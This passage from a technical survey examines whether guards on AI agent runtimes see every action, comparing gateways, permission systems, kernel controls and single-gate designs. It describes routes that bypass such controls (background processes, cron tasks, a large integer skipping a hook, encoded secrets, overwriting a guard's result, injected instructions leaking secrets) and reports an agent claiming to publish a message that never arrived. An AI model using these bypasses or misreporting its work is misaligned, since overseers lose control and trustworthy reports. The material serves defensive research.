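| Deferred execution | A task submitted to a scheduler or another background service |
| Outside tool dispatch | Effects of the model's text without a tool call; protocol messages other than tool calls; requests from a tool server to the runtime |

Some of these paths differ only in when the action happens. A command such as `npm test` normally ends before the tool returns, and Toyoda and colleagues treat everything it does as covered by the check on the tool call. A command that uses `nohup` can keep running after the tool returns, and no new check covers what it does then. A task submitted to cron, the standard Unix scheduler, is even harder to trace because a process unrelated to the agent runs it.

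The last family includes Aider, a coding assistant that reads edits from the model's text and applies them without a tool call. It also includes MCP's `resources/read` message, which `attach` sends in the small example runtime.

### Eight places to put a control

A path is *checked* if it crosses a point where the control evaluates a policy. It is *bypassed* if it crosses no such point and nothing blocks it. It is *prevented* if a mechanism outside the policy, such as a firewall that refuses all outgoing connections, blocks it. Some outcomes depend on the deployment. For example, a gateway (a program that inspects requests and relays them to tool servers) can check a nested call only if the tool sends that call through it.

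Toyoda and colleagues predicted the outcome for every path under each placement. Counting their predictions gives:

| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on the deployment | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same gateway, with direct outgoing connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct outgoing connections blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
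| The runtime's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Permission system and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the runtime | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five paths escape every placement below the kernel:

- tools that open files or sockets themselves
- connections through a local helper
- background processes
- tasks submitted to a scheduler
- requests from a tool server to the runtime

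A kernel control misses tools that only change memory, since these don't involve the kernel. Whether it checks a scheduled task depends on its hooks. The 13 checked paths are an upper bound, because the prediction assumes the control has a hook for every relevant event.

The row for a permission system and a gateway looks too pessimistic. Its prediction for nested calls and resource reads is "bypassed", but with a gateway alone, whether they are checked depends on the deployment. Adding a permission system shouldn't remove a check that the gateway makes.

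Toyoda and colleagues also conclude that combining controls below the kernel provides more information about actions but no more coverage. This is true of the five paths above, but their own predictions contradict it as a general rule. Blocking outgoing connections prevents direct network access, and a permission system checks subprocesses, so using both leaves fewer paths open than using either alone.

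### Comparing the control's log with kernel events

guardscope first examines a control's source code and predicts which paths it can check, citing files as evidence for each verdict. It then measures a running deployment:

1. A program called the runner starts the agent runtime, the control and the tool servers.
2. The runner submits an action that the policy must deny. It continues only after the control has refused the action and the denial has appeared in the control's log.
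3. The runner replays 15 fixed actions through the runtime. No language model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.
4. The runner collects the control's decision records and the kernel events from the same period.
5. A separate component matches the two and assigns an outcome to each action.

The second step includes the test because a control may start before it enforces anything, and actions replayed during that gap would look like bypasses. The test also fails if the control blocks actions but its log doesn't reach the runner.

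The kernel events come from Tracee, a monitoring tool that uses eBPF, a Linux mechanism for running small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. The components under test can't select or modify Tracee. Toyoda and colleagues treat the control's decision records only as claims, which they compare with the kernel events roughly as follows:

| Control's record | Kernel events | Outcome |
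|---|---|---|
| Allowed | The action took effect | Checked and allowed |
| Denied | No sign of the action | Checked and denied |
| Denied | The action took effect | A failed denial, which guardscope reports |
| None | The action took effect | Bypassed |
| None | A mechanism outside the policy blocked the action | Prevented |

To make the records matchable, the control must copy each tool call's identifier into its decision record, which also makes an invented identifier detectable. An action that bypasses the control has no decision record, so guardscope recognizes it by a target the researchers fixed in advance, such as a file or network address. This works well in a test, but on a computer doing ordinary work, nobody knows the targets beforehand, and Tracee's log also contains events from unrelated processes.

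### What the controls checked

Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight placements with Pi, an open-source agent runtime. The gateway was a module from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and the kernel control was ActPlane. The workload had seven tool calls and eight other actions:

| Placement | HTTP tool calls | Stdio tool calls | Direct network actions (2) | File writes, process starts and credential access (6) |
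|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| The same gateway, with outgoing connections blocked | Checked | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with outgoing connections blocked | Checked | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
| Each of the three placements inside the runtime | Checked | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
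| Kernel | Bypassed | Bypassed | One checked, one bypassed | Checked |

The permission system and gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without a policy decision. A log from these controls alone would have contained a decision for every tool call and no trace of the other eight actions.

ActPlane checked seven actions, allowing six and stopping one, but missed all seven tool calls. To the kernel, a call to a tool server is data passing through a network connection or a pipe, and ActPlane's hooks did not cover those channels. The only other action it missed was a message sent with UDP, a network protocol that lets a program send data without first opening a connection.

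ActPlane checked exactly the actions that the permission system and gateway missed, except for the UDP message. Together, the three should therefore cover 14 of the 15 actions, if they don't interfere with one another. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, but none of their eight placements includes this combination.

Repeating the simplest gateway test with OpenClaw produced the same counts as with Pi. This suggests that the gateway result doesn't depend on one runtime's code, but the other placements weren't compared across runtimes.

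*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a control that can either refuse a system call before the operation happens or use a kernel tracepoint to kill the process afterward. guardscope ran ActPlane in tracepoint mode, where its one denial killed a newly started process. A "checked" action in the kernel result may therefore have begun before the check, which is too late if the operation deletes a file.

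### How much the 15 actions establish

The workload's 15 actions don't correspond one to one with the 15 paths on the list. Toyoda and colleagues state that the workload exercised only four paths: HTTP tool calls, stdio tool calls, direct network access, and file or socket operations inside the runtime's process. The predictions for the other 11 are untested, including those for four of the five paths said to escape every control below the kernel.

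Toyoda and colleagues report that the runs confirmed their predictions for the kinds of action they tested, but the results for HTTP and stdio tool calls don't easily fit that description. They predicted that a kernel control would check these calls, and ActPlane missed them all. They explain the difference by treating the prediction as the most that any kernel control could cover. That is reasonable, but ActPlane's result doesn't confirm that some other kernel control could check these calls.

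The other result concerns subprocesses, which the controls at all three placements inside the runtime were predicted to check. Every process start in the workload bypassed those controls. Subprocesses aren't among the four paths that the workload exercised, so the researchers apparently classified these process starts as operations by the runtime itself. In that case, the prediction about subprocesses is untested. If the process starts do count as subprocesses, the runs contradict the prediction.

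Toyoda and colleagues also give contradictory accounts of tools that open files themselves. They first say this path has no dispatch for a permission system to inspect, but later distinguish it from Aider's text parsing because a tool call does exist. Their example is Claude Code's tools for reading, writing and editing files, but Anthropic's permission rules, described earlier, cover these tools.

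So a permission system does check the path in the example product. It would be clearer to divide this path in two, because a guard at the dispatcher can check a file tool that the model calls, but not a file operation that the runtime performs without a tool call, such as saving a session.

The list of paths may also be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues developed it with two AI models, GLM-5.3 and ChatGPT 6.1-Sol. The researchers and the models proposed lists independently, reviewed one another's proposals and agreed on a final version. This is a sensible way to find paths, but their agreement doesn't prove that the list is complete.

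The list does not account well for the unguarded call from `resume` in the small example runtime. It distinguishes actions mainly by how they leave the runtime, but the `resume` call differs in how it reaches the dispatcher. The call may be to an ordinary HTTP tool, a path that guardscope predicts a guard inside the runtime will check. A developer using the list would therefore need to test each path from every entry point.

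Even on the same path from the same entry point, a tool call can sometimes skip the check. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost, a system that can check tool calls in four places: inside the agent's process, at an MCP gateway, at a network proxy, and in a coding agent's hook. All four query the same decision service. Shaw generated 1,360 test cases with unusual values and found five for which the hook never contacted the service.

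Each of the five contained an integer of at least 2⁵³ or at most −2⁵³. Before sending a call to the decision service, the hook measured its size with a library that rejects such integers, and it treated any error from the library as meaning the input was too large. Sessions configured to refuse calls after an error refused them but recorded no decision. In sessions with the default setting, the hook also recorded no decision. It added one to a count of missing evidence and left the call to the coding agent's own permission system.

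An agent could therefore avoid the policy check by adding one large number to a call. This hook would still pass guardscope's workload if the replayed call contained only ordinary values. Testing each path once isn't enough when code that runs before the guard can fail on particular arguments.

Shaw also found that comparing decisions alone can miss faults. In one experiment, he removed the arguments from requests before they reached the decision service. In 97 of 217 cases the decision stayed the same, because the policy didn't depend on the missing arguments. Comparing the recorded request with the original call revealed these faults. A later change to the policy could have made the missing arguments affect the decision.

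### Knowing about an action and knowing what it means

The guard placements that cover the most paths provide the least information about each action. A guard inside the runtime can inspect the tool's name, its arguments and sometimes the conversation that led to the call. A gateway receives the name and arguments of the calls that pass through it. A kernel control receives file paths, network addresses and process history, but nothing that identifies the tool or the conversation.

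Like Anthropic's path rules, other tool-call checks don't cover what a program does once it runs. One example is Prempti, an experimental guard for coding agents from the developers of the security monitor Falco. According to *Introducing Prempti* (2026), a post from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, when an agent compiles and runs a malicious C program, Prempti receives only the commands `gcc main.c -o main` and `./main`, not the system calls the program makes.

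guardscope's definition of "checked" is broad for subprocesses. If a guard approves `./main` in this example, guardscope counts everything the program does before it exits as checked. Complete mediation would require a separate check on each file write and network request the program makes.

Zheng and colleagues had an agent produce 114 sequences of actions that broke a project's rules. Some broke a rule directly in a tool call. Others put the forbidden action in a script, or hid it in a file that ran as part of a harmless-looking command. Three controls that inspected tool calls detected 34% to 40% of the violations and almost none of the hidden ones. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations.

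Even when a guard works in the kernel, someone must first translate a rule such as "run the tests before committing" into particular programs and files. In these tests, a language model did this, and some of its rules were too narrow or too broad. After the model revised the rules once, using evidence from violations that ActPlane had missed, detection rose to 95%. A rule can also miss the same action in another form. For example, ActPlane can stop a process called `git` from making a commit, but a custom Git client with a different name would avoid that rule.

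Zheng and colleagues claim only that ActPlane checks every event that reaches a configured hook, which leaves out operations with no hook. In a separate set of workplace tasks, ActPlane failed to stop 28 of 106 unsafe outcomes. Some of the 28 involved uploads or database changes inside another service, where ActPlane's hooks did not apply.

Monitoring products are also divided between application logs and system logs. *AgentSight* (2025), a paper on system-level monitoring, states that application logs cannot record what happens outside the agent's process and that system logs cannot show whether an action is harmful or legitimate. Matching the two is difficult when an action happens long after the agent sets it up. For example, an agent may add a task to cron and exit, and an hour later cron starts a process with no link to the agent in the kernel's process tree.

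*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) is designed to link system activity to the prompt that led to it. It reads the agent's messages to and from the model before encryption or after decryption, and gives each new prompt a number. It attaches that number to the process handling the prompt, then to any file the process writes. When another process opens the file, it gets the number too. In a test with a malicious cron task, this linked a later network connection to the prompt that had created the task.

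AgentLoupe only observes actions, so it would not have stopped the connection. But its labels could help explain scheduled tasks and background processes, two of the paths that guardscope predicts will escape controls below the kernel. Bao and colleagues tested their tool on two attacks and had not measured how often it misses a connection or creates a false one.

### A guard combined with a sandbox

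A developer could use a guard to inspect the meaning of tool calls and a sandbox to restrict what the resulting processes can reach. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested such a combination. Their table of what each layer can inspect shows how differently the same action looks to each one:

| Action | What the guard can inspect | What the sandbox can inspect |
|---|---|---|
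| Read a file | The path in the tool call | The file that the path leads to |
| Write a file | The path in the tool call | Whether the location is writable |
| Send a web request | The service's name and the content | The network destination |
| Run a shell command | The text of the command | The files and network connections it tries to use |

The difference mattered for file writes. Some attacks tried to write to a protected file through an alias, a second path to the same file. The guard compared the text of the path with its list of protected locations, found no match and allowed the write. The sandbox had made the protected location read-only, so the write failed whichever path the agent used.

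Web requests caused the opposite problem. The agent needed to upload status reports, but the sandbox blocked all network access, so Singh and Srinivasa added a relay outside the sandbox that sent any request the guard had approved. The guard approved requests based on their destination. If a malicious instruction in a project file told the agent to include a secret in a report to a permitted service, the guard approved the upload and the relay delivered the secret.

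They compared five configurations on two sets of tasks, running each task twice per configuration. To decide whether an attack had caused harm, they examined the requests that arrived at test servers and compared files before and after the run, rather than relying on the controls' logs.

| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, small set | Normal runs completed, small set | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Normal runs completed, larger set |
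|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and relay | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check for secrets | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all the observed harm but also stopped every legitimate upload. The relay restored the uploads but also allowed some of the harm. guardscope would probably count a harmful upload as checked and allowed, since the guard received the request and made a decision. The guard's error was to check only the destination, even though it also had the content of the request.

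The last configuration refused any upload containing a complete line from the project's file of secrets. This worked in the small set. In the larger set, the agent twice sent a secret value without its label, so the check found no match. In a separate test, the agent encoded the whole file before sending it, which also defeated the check. The researchers' own detector missed three encoded disclosures, which they found only by decoding the saved requests. Even an analyst who examines delivered data can therefore understate the harm by searching for too few forms of a secret.

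The case study used one model and attacks the researchers wrote themselves, so the percentages don't predict how often these failures would occur elsewhere. The sandbox configurations also included some checks inside the runtime, so some refusals may have come from those checks rather than the operating system. The relay result doesn't depend on the exact rates, because one delivered secret is enough to show that approving a destination doesn't cover the content sent there.

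Singh and Srinivasa then tried a stricter rule that permitted only a few exact messages. It blocked both attack runs, but it also blocked both legitimate runs because the agent had written a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n. A revised rule accepted either form of line break and decoded the message before comparing it with the permitted text. It allowed both legitimate uploads and still blocked both attacks. In the four runs where the first version blocked an upload, the agent reported that it had published the message, although the test server had received nothing.

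## Agent runtimes built around a single gate

A developer can also avoid the search for unguarded routes by removing most of the routes. In a single-gate design, tools and other untrusted code can write a file or open a connection only through the gate, just as programs in Anderson's design had to go through the reference monitor.

This changes what the developer has to show. Let U be the code that might misbehave, including any programs the agent writes, and let K be the set of channels through which U can affect anything outside itself. Complete mediation now requires two facts:

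> Every effect of U leaves through a channel in K, and the gate checks everything that passes through K.

Neither fact depends on the functions inside U, so a plug-in can add routes to U without affecting the argument. The developer instead has to establish that K is complete and that U cannot alter the gate.

### Keeping the guard out of reach

Most guards in agent frameworks run in the same process as the tools. Son points out that other code in that process has the same privileges as the guard. Besides replacing the checking function, it can call a system function without ever loading the guard's library, or wait for the guard's answer and change it:

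```python
result = guard.check(call)       # {"allowed": False}
result["allowed"] = True
```

This kind of tampering doesn't require a bug in the library, so fixing the library's bugs doesn't prevent it. The tampering can also invalidate a conclusion drawn from the source code.

Moving the guard to a separate process protects its memory, but the tools can still open files without going through the guard. They therefore also need a sandbox that blocks the ways around it. Son's Governed MCP runs agents as WebAssembly (WASM), a bytecode whose programs can reach the outside only through functions the host supplies. AgentBouncer puts the tools in a container, separate from both the agent and the guard.

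Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, enclose the entire agent, with its tools and every process it starts, in a microVM, a small virtual machine. Their monitor runs on the host computer. A file write crosses the boundary in the same form whether it comes from a tool call or from a script the agent has just written. The researchers state three guarantees, which hold even if the agent is hostile:

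- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

These guarantees assume that the virtual machine has no unmonitored channels to the outside. The first follows almost directly from that assumption, so most of the verification is listing the machine's outside connections. That list should be much shorter than the call graph of an agent runtime. Hempel and colleagues also assume that the host, the isolation layer and the monitor work correctly, and they exclude escapes from the virtual machine.

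The agent may send data to its model provider without a decision from the monitor. This is the only exception to mediation, and it relies on treating the connection as internal and assuming that the provider doesn't cooperate with an attacker. Running the model inside the virtual machine would remove the exception. The monitor adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

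### Giving the credentials to the gate

Some operations need a credential, such as the access token for a company's issue tracker. If only the gate holds the token, a request that bypasses the gate reaches the tracker but cannot authenticate.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization gateway that runs on a different machine from the agent. The gateway governs only the tools routed through it, so an agent that also has a built-in shell could ignore it. The design offers three remedies of increasing strength:

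1. A command-line tool reads the configuration files of common runtimes and reports an error if the gateway appears alongside built-in shell, file or web tools that overlap with it.
2. The operator puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, and gives it no access to the host's files. A built-in tool can still run, but it has nothing to act on.
3. A credential broker keeps the secrets on the gateway. The agent's requests contain named placeholders, and the gateway substitutes the real values only after it has authorized the call.

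The configuration scan can find a known mistake in the settings but not an unguarded path in the runtime's code. The broker makes such a path less useful. For services that require a credential, the developer only has to show that the agent's machine never holds a usable secret, not that every request passes the gateway. This means examining files, environment variables and whatever the tools return.

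This doesn't protect anything a tool can reach without a credential. A tool could still delete local files or send the user's documents to a public website, so the network restriction is necessary too. The claim in *aiAuthZ* also covers only long-lived credentials. Keeping secrets off the agent's machine would have helped in Singh and Srinivasa's tests, where the relay delivered secrets that the agent had read from a project file.

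### Governed MCP and its 123 paths

Son built Governed MCP into the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. WASM agents reach files, the network and MCP tools through host functions, which are supposed to call `governance_check_host()` before they have any side effect. The kernel function `call_tool_raw` runs an MCP tool without a check. It is private to its Rust package, so the compiler rejects calls from other packages, but a programmer could still add one inside the same package.

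The gate checks the call's format and the agent's trust level and request rate. It then looks for known attack patterns, uses a language model to judge whether the action is dangerous, and applies a list of written rules. If the model is unavailable, the gate denies every call.

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Son reported that all 123 paths from agents to the system went through the gate. A test program had generated these paths from the definitions of 15 host functions. It produced one path for every combination of argument types and every error branch that led to a side effect, which came to about eight per function. A counter inside the gate showed that each path triggered one check.

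All 123 paths therefore began at the same 15 functions. Testing a function eight ways can reveal a branch that skips the check, but not an entry point missing from the list of functions. The 48 attacks on AEGIS had a similar weakness because they varied the content of a call but not its route.

Son withdrew the figure in the July 2026 revision. A new test harness covers host functions, MCP tools, and the system calls available to programs that run outside the WASM sandbox in the processor's unprivileged mode. It counts 59 paths:

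- 43 pass the gate: 15 host functions, 20 MCP tools and eight system calls.
- Five only read metadata.
- Five touch no resource that the gate governs.
- Six reach a governed resource without passing the gate. These are the system calls `put`, `fetch`, `kv_set`, `kv_get`, `send_msg` and `recv_msg`.

Son plans to gate the six system calls in a later release. Until then, he limits the claim of complete mediation to host functions and MCP tools. An agent in the WASM sandbox cannot make system calls directly, so the gap affects programs outside that sandbox.

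The new count gives path coverage of 43/59, or 73%. If the ten paths in the middle two groups need no check, coverage is 43/49, or 88%. The earlier figure was 100% because the test had left out system calls. A list of the unguarded operations is more informative than any of these percentages, since each percentage depends on which paths are counted.

In the written argument, Son names two host functions that only read metadata, but the revised count includes three. The paper's conclusion describes a gate enforced across all 18 host functions, but by that count the gate checks 15. The harness tested the 20 MCP tools by dry run, which is evidence that the gate receives their calls, but not that the tools do only what the calls describe. All 20 belong to Anima OS's own MCP server, because connecting to external servers over HTTP is still future work.

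Son's argument covers synchronous calls, in which the agent waits for the operation to finish. It assumes that the kernel has no exploitable flaws and that the compiler correctly confines WASM programs, although Son notes that past compiler bugs have broken this confinement. It does not cover check-to-use gaps that arise when agents run concurrently, or data that agents exchange through shared memory. Adding a host function or an error branch would have required a new list of paths even under the original method.

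A call that goes through the gate can also be judged wrongly. On Son's own set of 101 tool calls, the gate blocked 30 of the 37 dangerous ones and nine of the 64 harmless ones. In hosted tests, the default model took about 358 milliseconds to judge each call. The 65 milliseconds given in the first version was the time to process a single token.

### A verified decision and an unverified caller

A proof can cover the guard's decision itself. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) wrote a guard's decision core in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs about the code. The Lean program runs as a separate process and keeps the permissions, the quotas and a record of earlier calls. Python code translates the policy, forwards each proposed call to Lean and runs the tool if Lean allows it.

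In their main example, an agent has to extract the public fields of a private report, look up Alice's address and send her the result at most once. When the agent proposes to send a message, Lean retrieves the stored body and recipient. It checks that the body is public and came from the tool `Sanitize`, that the recipient matches the address from the designated directory, and that the user's and the application's quotas both allow another message. Lean deducts the message from both quotas before Python calls the mail tool, so the agent uses up its one attempt even if the tool fails.

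The proofs establish properties of the core that depend on the behavior of the surrounding code:

| What the paper proves | What must hold outside the core |
|---|---|
| Both permission lists allow every admitted effect, and no permission exceeds its quota | Tools perform only the effects they declare |
| An argument came from the tool that the policy requires | The records of which data each call used are complete, and that tool does what it claims |
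| Each approval allows one dispatch at most, with exactly the approved arguments | Every call goes through the core, one at a time, and only trusted code issues approvals |

The last row includes complete mediation among its assumptions. Shivakumar and colleagues say that Python must invoke exactly the operation and arguments that Lean checked, and none of their proofs covers the whole connection between the two. They warn specifically about frameworks that catch an error from a guard and continue, as this code does:

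```python
try:
    lean_check(call)             # raises an error on denial
except Exception as error:
    log(error)
run_tool(call)
```

Lean correctly denies the call here, but the tool runs anyway, and every theorem about the core remains true. The theorems would also remain true if the Python code sent one set of arguments to Lean and another to the tool.

The separate process protects Lean's memory, but the Python process can still run tools. Agenra protects its Python interface by checking object identity, and Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. A malicious tool in the Python process could call another tool directly, without changing anything in Lean. To prevent this, credentials and file and network access would have to be behind the gate too.

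Verification is still useful for decisions that are easy to get wrong. Suppose a policy lists two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A, and the guard uses the first permission that matches. If a developer widens the first permission to cover both files, deleting A uses it up. The guard then refuses to delete B but would allow a second deletion of A. Agenra can check whether a policy change preserves previously possible workflows. In a test set written by the researchers, it certified all 21 changes that preserved them and none of the 30 that did not.

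A proof can't add a rule missing from the policy, however. In tests with two language models, fixed attacks caused an unguarded agent to send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs with one model and one of 20 with the other. Agenra and a simple handwritten guard each reduced both counts to zero. When the researchers replayed other calls captured during the trials, Agenra admitted five that the handwritten guard rejected, because the policy did not yet require the message body to come from `Sanitize`. Adding that requirement made Agenra reject all five.

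The tests also included a batch tool that performed more effects than its declaration listed. The core allowed an undeclared deletion because it could check only the declaration.

Metis also has its gate inside the runtime but reduces the number of ways to reach a tool. Built-in tools, plug-ins and MCP tools all come from one registry. Interactive and automated sessions use the same gate, and a sub-agent gets a copy of the gate with a restricted set of tools. A tool that runs a sequence of shell commands sends each command through the permission check. In the small example runtime, by contrast, `save_page` calls other tools without a permission check.

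If a model requests several calls at once, Metis settles all the questions to the user before it starts any of them. Let A be the calls that need an answer and P the calls that Metis eventually admits. The rule is

> max t_decision(u) over all u in A ≤ min t_start(v) over all v in P.

The runtime emits an event for each permission decision, tool result and delegation. Links between the events form a typed graph that records their order and shows which result belongs to which call. An auditor can therefore search the graph for a tool execution with no permission decision before it. But the runtime itself emits the events, so an operation that skips the emitting code is not recorded. The controls' own logs had the same gap in guardscope's tests. Matching results to calls by identifier can also fail. In one test of *Metis*, two calls shared an identifier, so it could not distinguish their results.

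The evaluation of the gate covered five routes: a built-in tool for writing files, the shell, an alias, an MCP tool, and an MCP tool loaded by a plug-in. Each route was tested with one authorized and one unauthorized change, and all ten decisions were correct. However, the test called the decision function, `CanUse`, directly and never executed a tool. The results therefore show that the gate decides correctly when it is called, but not that the code on each route calls it.

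Another test covered sub-agents. With the copied gate and the restricted tool set in place, Metis blocked an unauthorized effect and hid all five tools that the sub-agent might have used to escape its limits. With both protections removed, the effect occurred and all five tools were visible. The test had only one case per condition and doesn't show which protection was responsible.

*Metis* also documents some weaknesses. In its bypass mode, fixed checks for dangerous commands still apply, but if the optional classifier that follows them fails, the call goes ahead. A companion program that controls the mouse and keyboard caches which application is in front for 250 milliseconds. If another window comes forward during that time, a click that the gate approved for one application can land in another.

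### When a permitted tool can run any code

As the Prempti example showed, a gate for tool calls receives the command that starts a program, not the operations the program then performs. Even a complete command can be hard to judge. Son's gate allowed a one-line shell loop that hid every file in a web server's directory by renaming it.

Agenra's proofs assume that tools perform only their declared effects. A general shell tool could satisfy this assumption only by declaring everything that programs started from the shell can do, and a permission that broad would restrict very little. Checking those programs' individual operations requires a gate below the tool.

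*AgentBouncer* illustrates the difference with a malicious tool called `validate_patch`. The tool checks a code change, as described, and then tries to delete `/etc/gshadow`, which stores group passwords. Neither the tool call nor its output reveals this. AgentBouncer receives the deletion as a separate request and blocks it, and the agent can still finish its work.

AgentBouncer relies on seccomp, a Linux feature that can make the kernel hold a program's system calls until another process answers. It uses seccomp for calls that involve files, networks, processes or the execution of programs. A network system call usually contains only an address and a port, so the tools have to send outside connections through a proxy, which decrypts web requests and gives the guard their full address and content. A developer would also have to block io_uring, the interface for batched requests, because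 seccomp does not inspect the individual operations in a batch.

A normal coding task required an average of 28,167 decisions. About 97% matched a fixed list of 60 permitted patterns, and nearly all the rest were settled by reusing earlier decisions. A language model made the remaining 7.8 decisions per task. Without the list and the reuse, the model's decisions would have taken about 25 hours per task.

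Because of these shortcuts, most operations are not judged individually. In one run, the model allowed a harmless read of a file under `/sys` and extended the permission to the whole directory. The malicious tool later read a kernel setting there without a new decision. Such reuse accounted for two of the 36 successful attacks.

The researchers combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of getting the agent to run the attack, for a total of 340 attacks. They also ran 85 normal coding tasks without an attack:

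| Control | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Drift, which compares tool calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel, which kills a process after a harmful event | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer with only its fixed list | 0% | 8.2% |

Drift failed to stop any attack hidden in a malicious tool because it examines only the tool calls and their output. AgentSentinel monitors what happens while a tool runs, but 24 attacks took full effect even though it killed the process. The fixed list alone stopped every attack, but it also prevented the agent from saving changes to the source code.

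Most of AgentBouncer's failures were wrong decisions about operations it had intercepted. Many of these operations, such as reading a configuration file, looked harmless in isolation. The model also doesn't receive the content a program writes to a file. As a result, five of 20 attacks added malicious code to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that runs when the user opens a shell.

As with AEGIS, the attacks were not attempts to evade the interception itself, so they are weak evidence that the list of intercepted system calls is complete. AgentBouncer increased the average time for a normal task from 60 to 108 seconds.

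Kairos gives the gate more evidence by delaying some decisions. Hempel and colleagues describe an agent that follows a set-up guide written by an attacker. The guide tells it to install a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before saving a set of changes. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing all of them would disrupt normal work. Kairos handles this case as follows:

1. The monitor saves the script in a temporary copy of the project that only the agent can access.
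2. The agent continues working and commits its changes, which runs the script.
3. The script tries to send the user's private key to the attacker, and the policy refuses the request.
4. A language model reviews the record of what happened and discards the script.

The monitor can also delay a network request if the agent doesn't need the reply; otherwise it has to decide before sending. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in an agent's data, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of normal tasks, compared with 82.7% without Kairos. A stricter version that refused everything the written policy couldn't settle stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of normal tasks.

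Delay helps only if the harm becomes apparent before the monitor has to release the effect. An agent might add code that does nothing until an automated build runs it the next day. *AgentBouncer* acknowledges this limit. As with ActPlane, the gate also can't check what happens on remote services, such as what a job does on a cloud server after the gate permits the request that starts it.

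## A worked verification of a small agent runtime

A single gate is easiest to build into a new runtime. A developer whose runtime already has routes around the guard has to find and close them, and can practice on the small example runtime. The listing below repeats the example's five routes in shorter form and adds the functions that produce the effects, marked W, N, M and R.

```python
def run_turn(session):                            # entry point
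    call = parse(model(session.messages))
    if guard(call, session.policy):
        session.messages.append(dispatch(call, session))

def resume(saved_file):                           # entry point
    session = load(saved_file)
    if session.pending:
        dispatch(session.pending, session)        # no guard
    run_turn(session)

def attach(session, uri):                         # entry point
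    session.messages.append(read_resource(uri))   # no guard

def dispatch(call, session):
    return TOOLS[call.name](session, **call.args)

def delegate(session, task):
    child = Session(task, policy=session.policy)
    run_turn(child)
    return child.messages[-1]

def save_page(session, url, path):
    return write_file(session, path, fetch(session, url))

def write_file(session, path, text):
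    open(path, "w").write(text)                                    # W

def fetch(session, url):
    return http_get(url)                                           # N

def mcp_tool(server, name):               # makes one function per MCP tool
    return lambda session, **args: server.send("tools/call", name, args)  # M

def read_resource(uri):
    return server_for(uri).send("resources/read", uri)             # R
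```

### Listing operations from the effects upward

The safer starting point for the analysis is every library function that can change or contact something outside the process, because starting from the existing guard call would miss `read_resource`. Searching for these functions gives six results, two of which are unrelated to tools.

| Code | Effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `open` in `write_file` | W: writes a file | Controlled |
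| `http_get` in `fetch` | N: sends a web request | Controlled |
| `send` in `mcp_tool` | M: calls a tool on a server | Controlled |
| `send` in `read_resource` | R: reads from a server | Controlled |
| `model` | Sends the conversation to the model provider | Excluded: the operator fixes the address |
| `load`, and the code that saves sessions | Reads and writes session files | Excluded: the operator fixes the directory |

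The last exclusion holds only if the policy denies tools any access to the session directory. Otherwise, an agent could use `write_file` to edit its own saved session and wait for `resume` to run the result.

Google worked in the same order to prevent cross-site scripting, an attack in which an outsider's text runs as code in a web page. In *If It’s Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, Wang, Bangert and Kern describe reading the specifications for web pages by hand to list every browser function that can run text as code. They then added functions from outside libraries that do so indirectly, and wrote rules about who may call the functions only after the list was done. They could not cover every undocumented browser feature, and an agent developer has the same problem with a large library that opens files or connections internally.

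### The call graph and the deletion test

The dispatcher's lookup in `TOOLS` is an indirect call, so it gets an edge to every registered tool:

```
run_turn      --[guard]-->  dispatch
resume        ----------->  dispatch, run_turn
attach        ----------->  read_resource
dispatch      ----------->  write_file, fetch, MCP tools, delegate, save_page
delegate      ----------->  run_turn
save_page     ----------->  fetch, write_file
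write_file    ----------->  W
fetch         ----------->  N
MCP tools     ----------->  M
read_resource ----------->  R
```

The guard dominates a controlled operation if no entry point can reach that operation once the edge through the guard is deleted. With that edge deleted, a forward search from `run_turn` reaches no controlled operation, but a search from `resume` reaches W, N and M, and a search from `attach` reaches R. The guard therefore dominates none of the four operations, even though it checks every ordinary tool call.

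Suppose the developer adds a guard call to `resume` and `attach` and repeats the search. It now reaches nothing, but one fault remains. When the model calls `save_page`, the guard receives that name and its arguments, and the code then writes a file without a decision about the write. The definition of complete mediation requires a guard call on the object of each operation, so a check of `save_page` shouldn't count as a check of `write_file`. With that condition, the original routes compare as follows:

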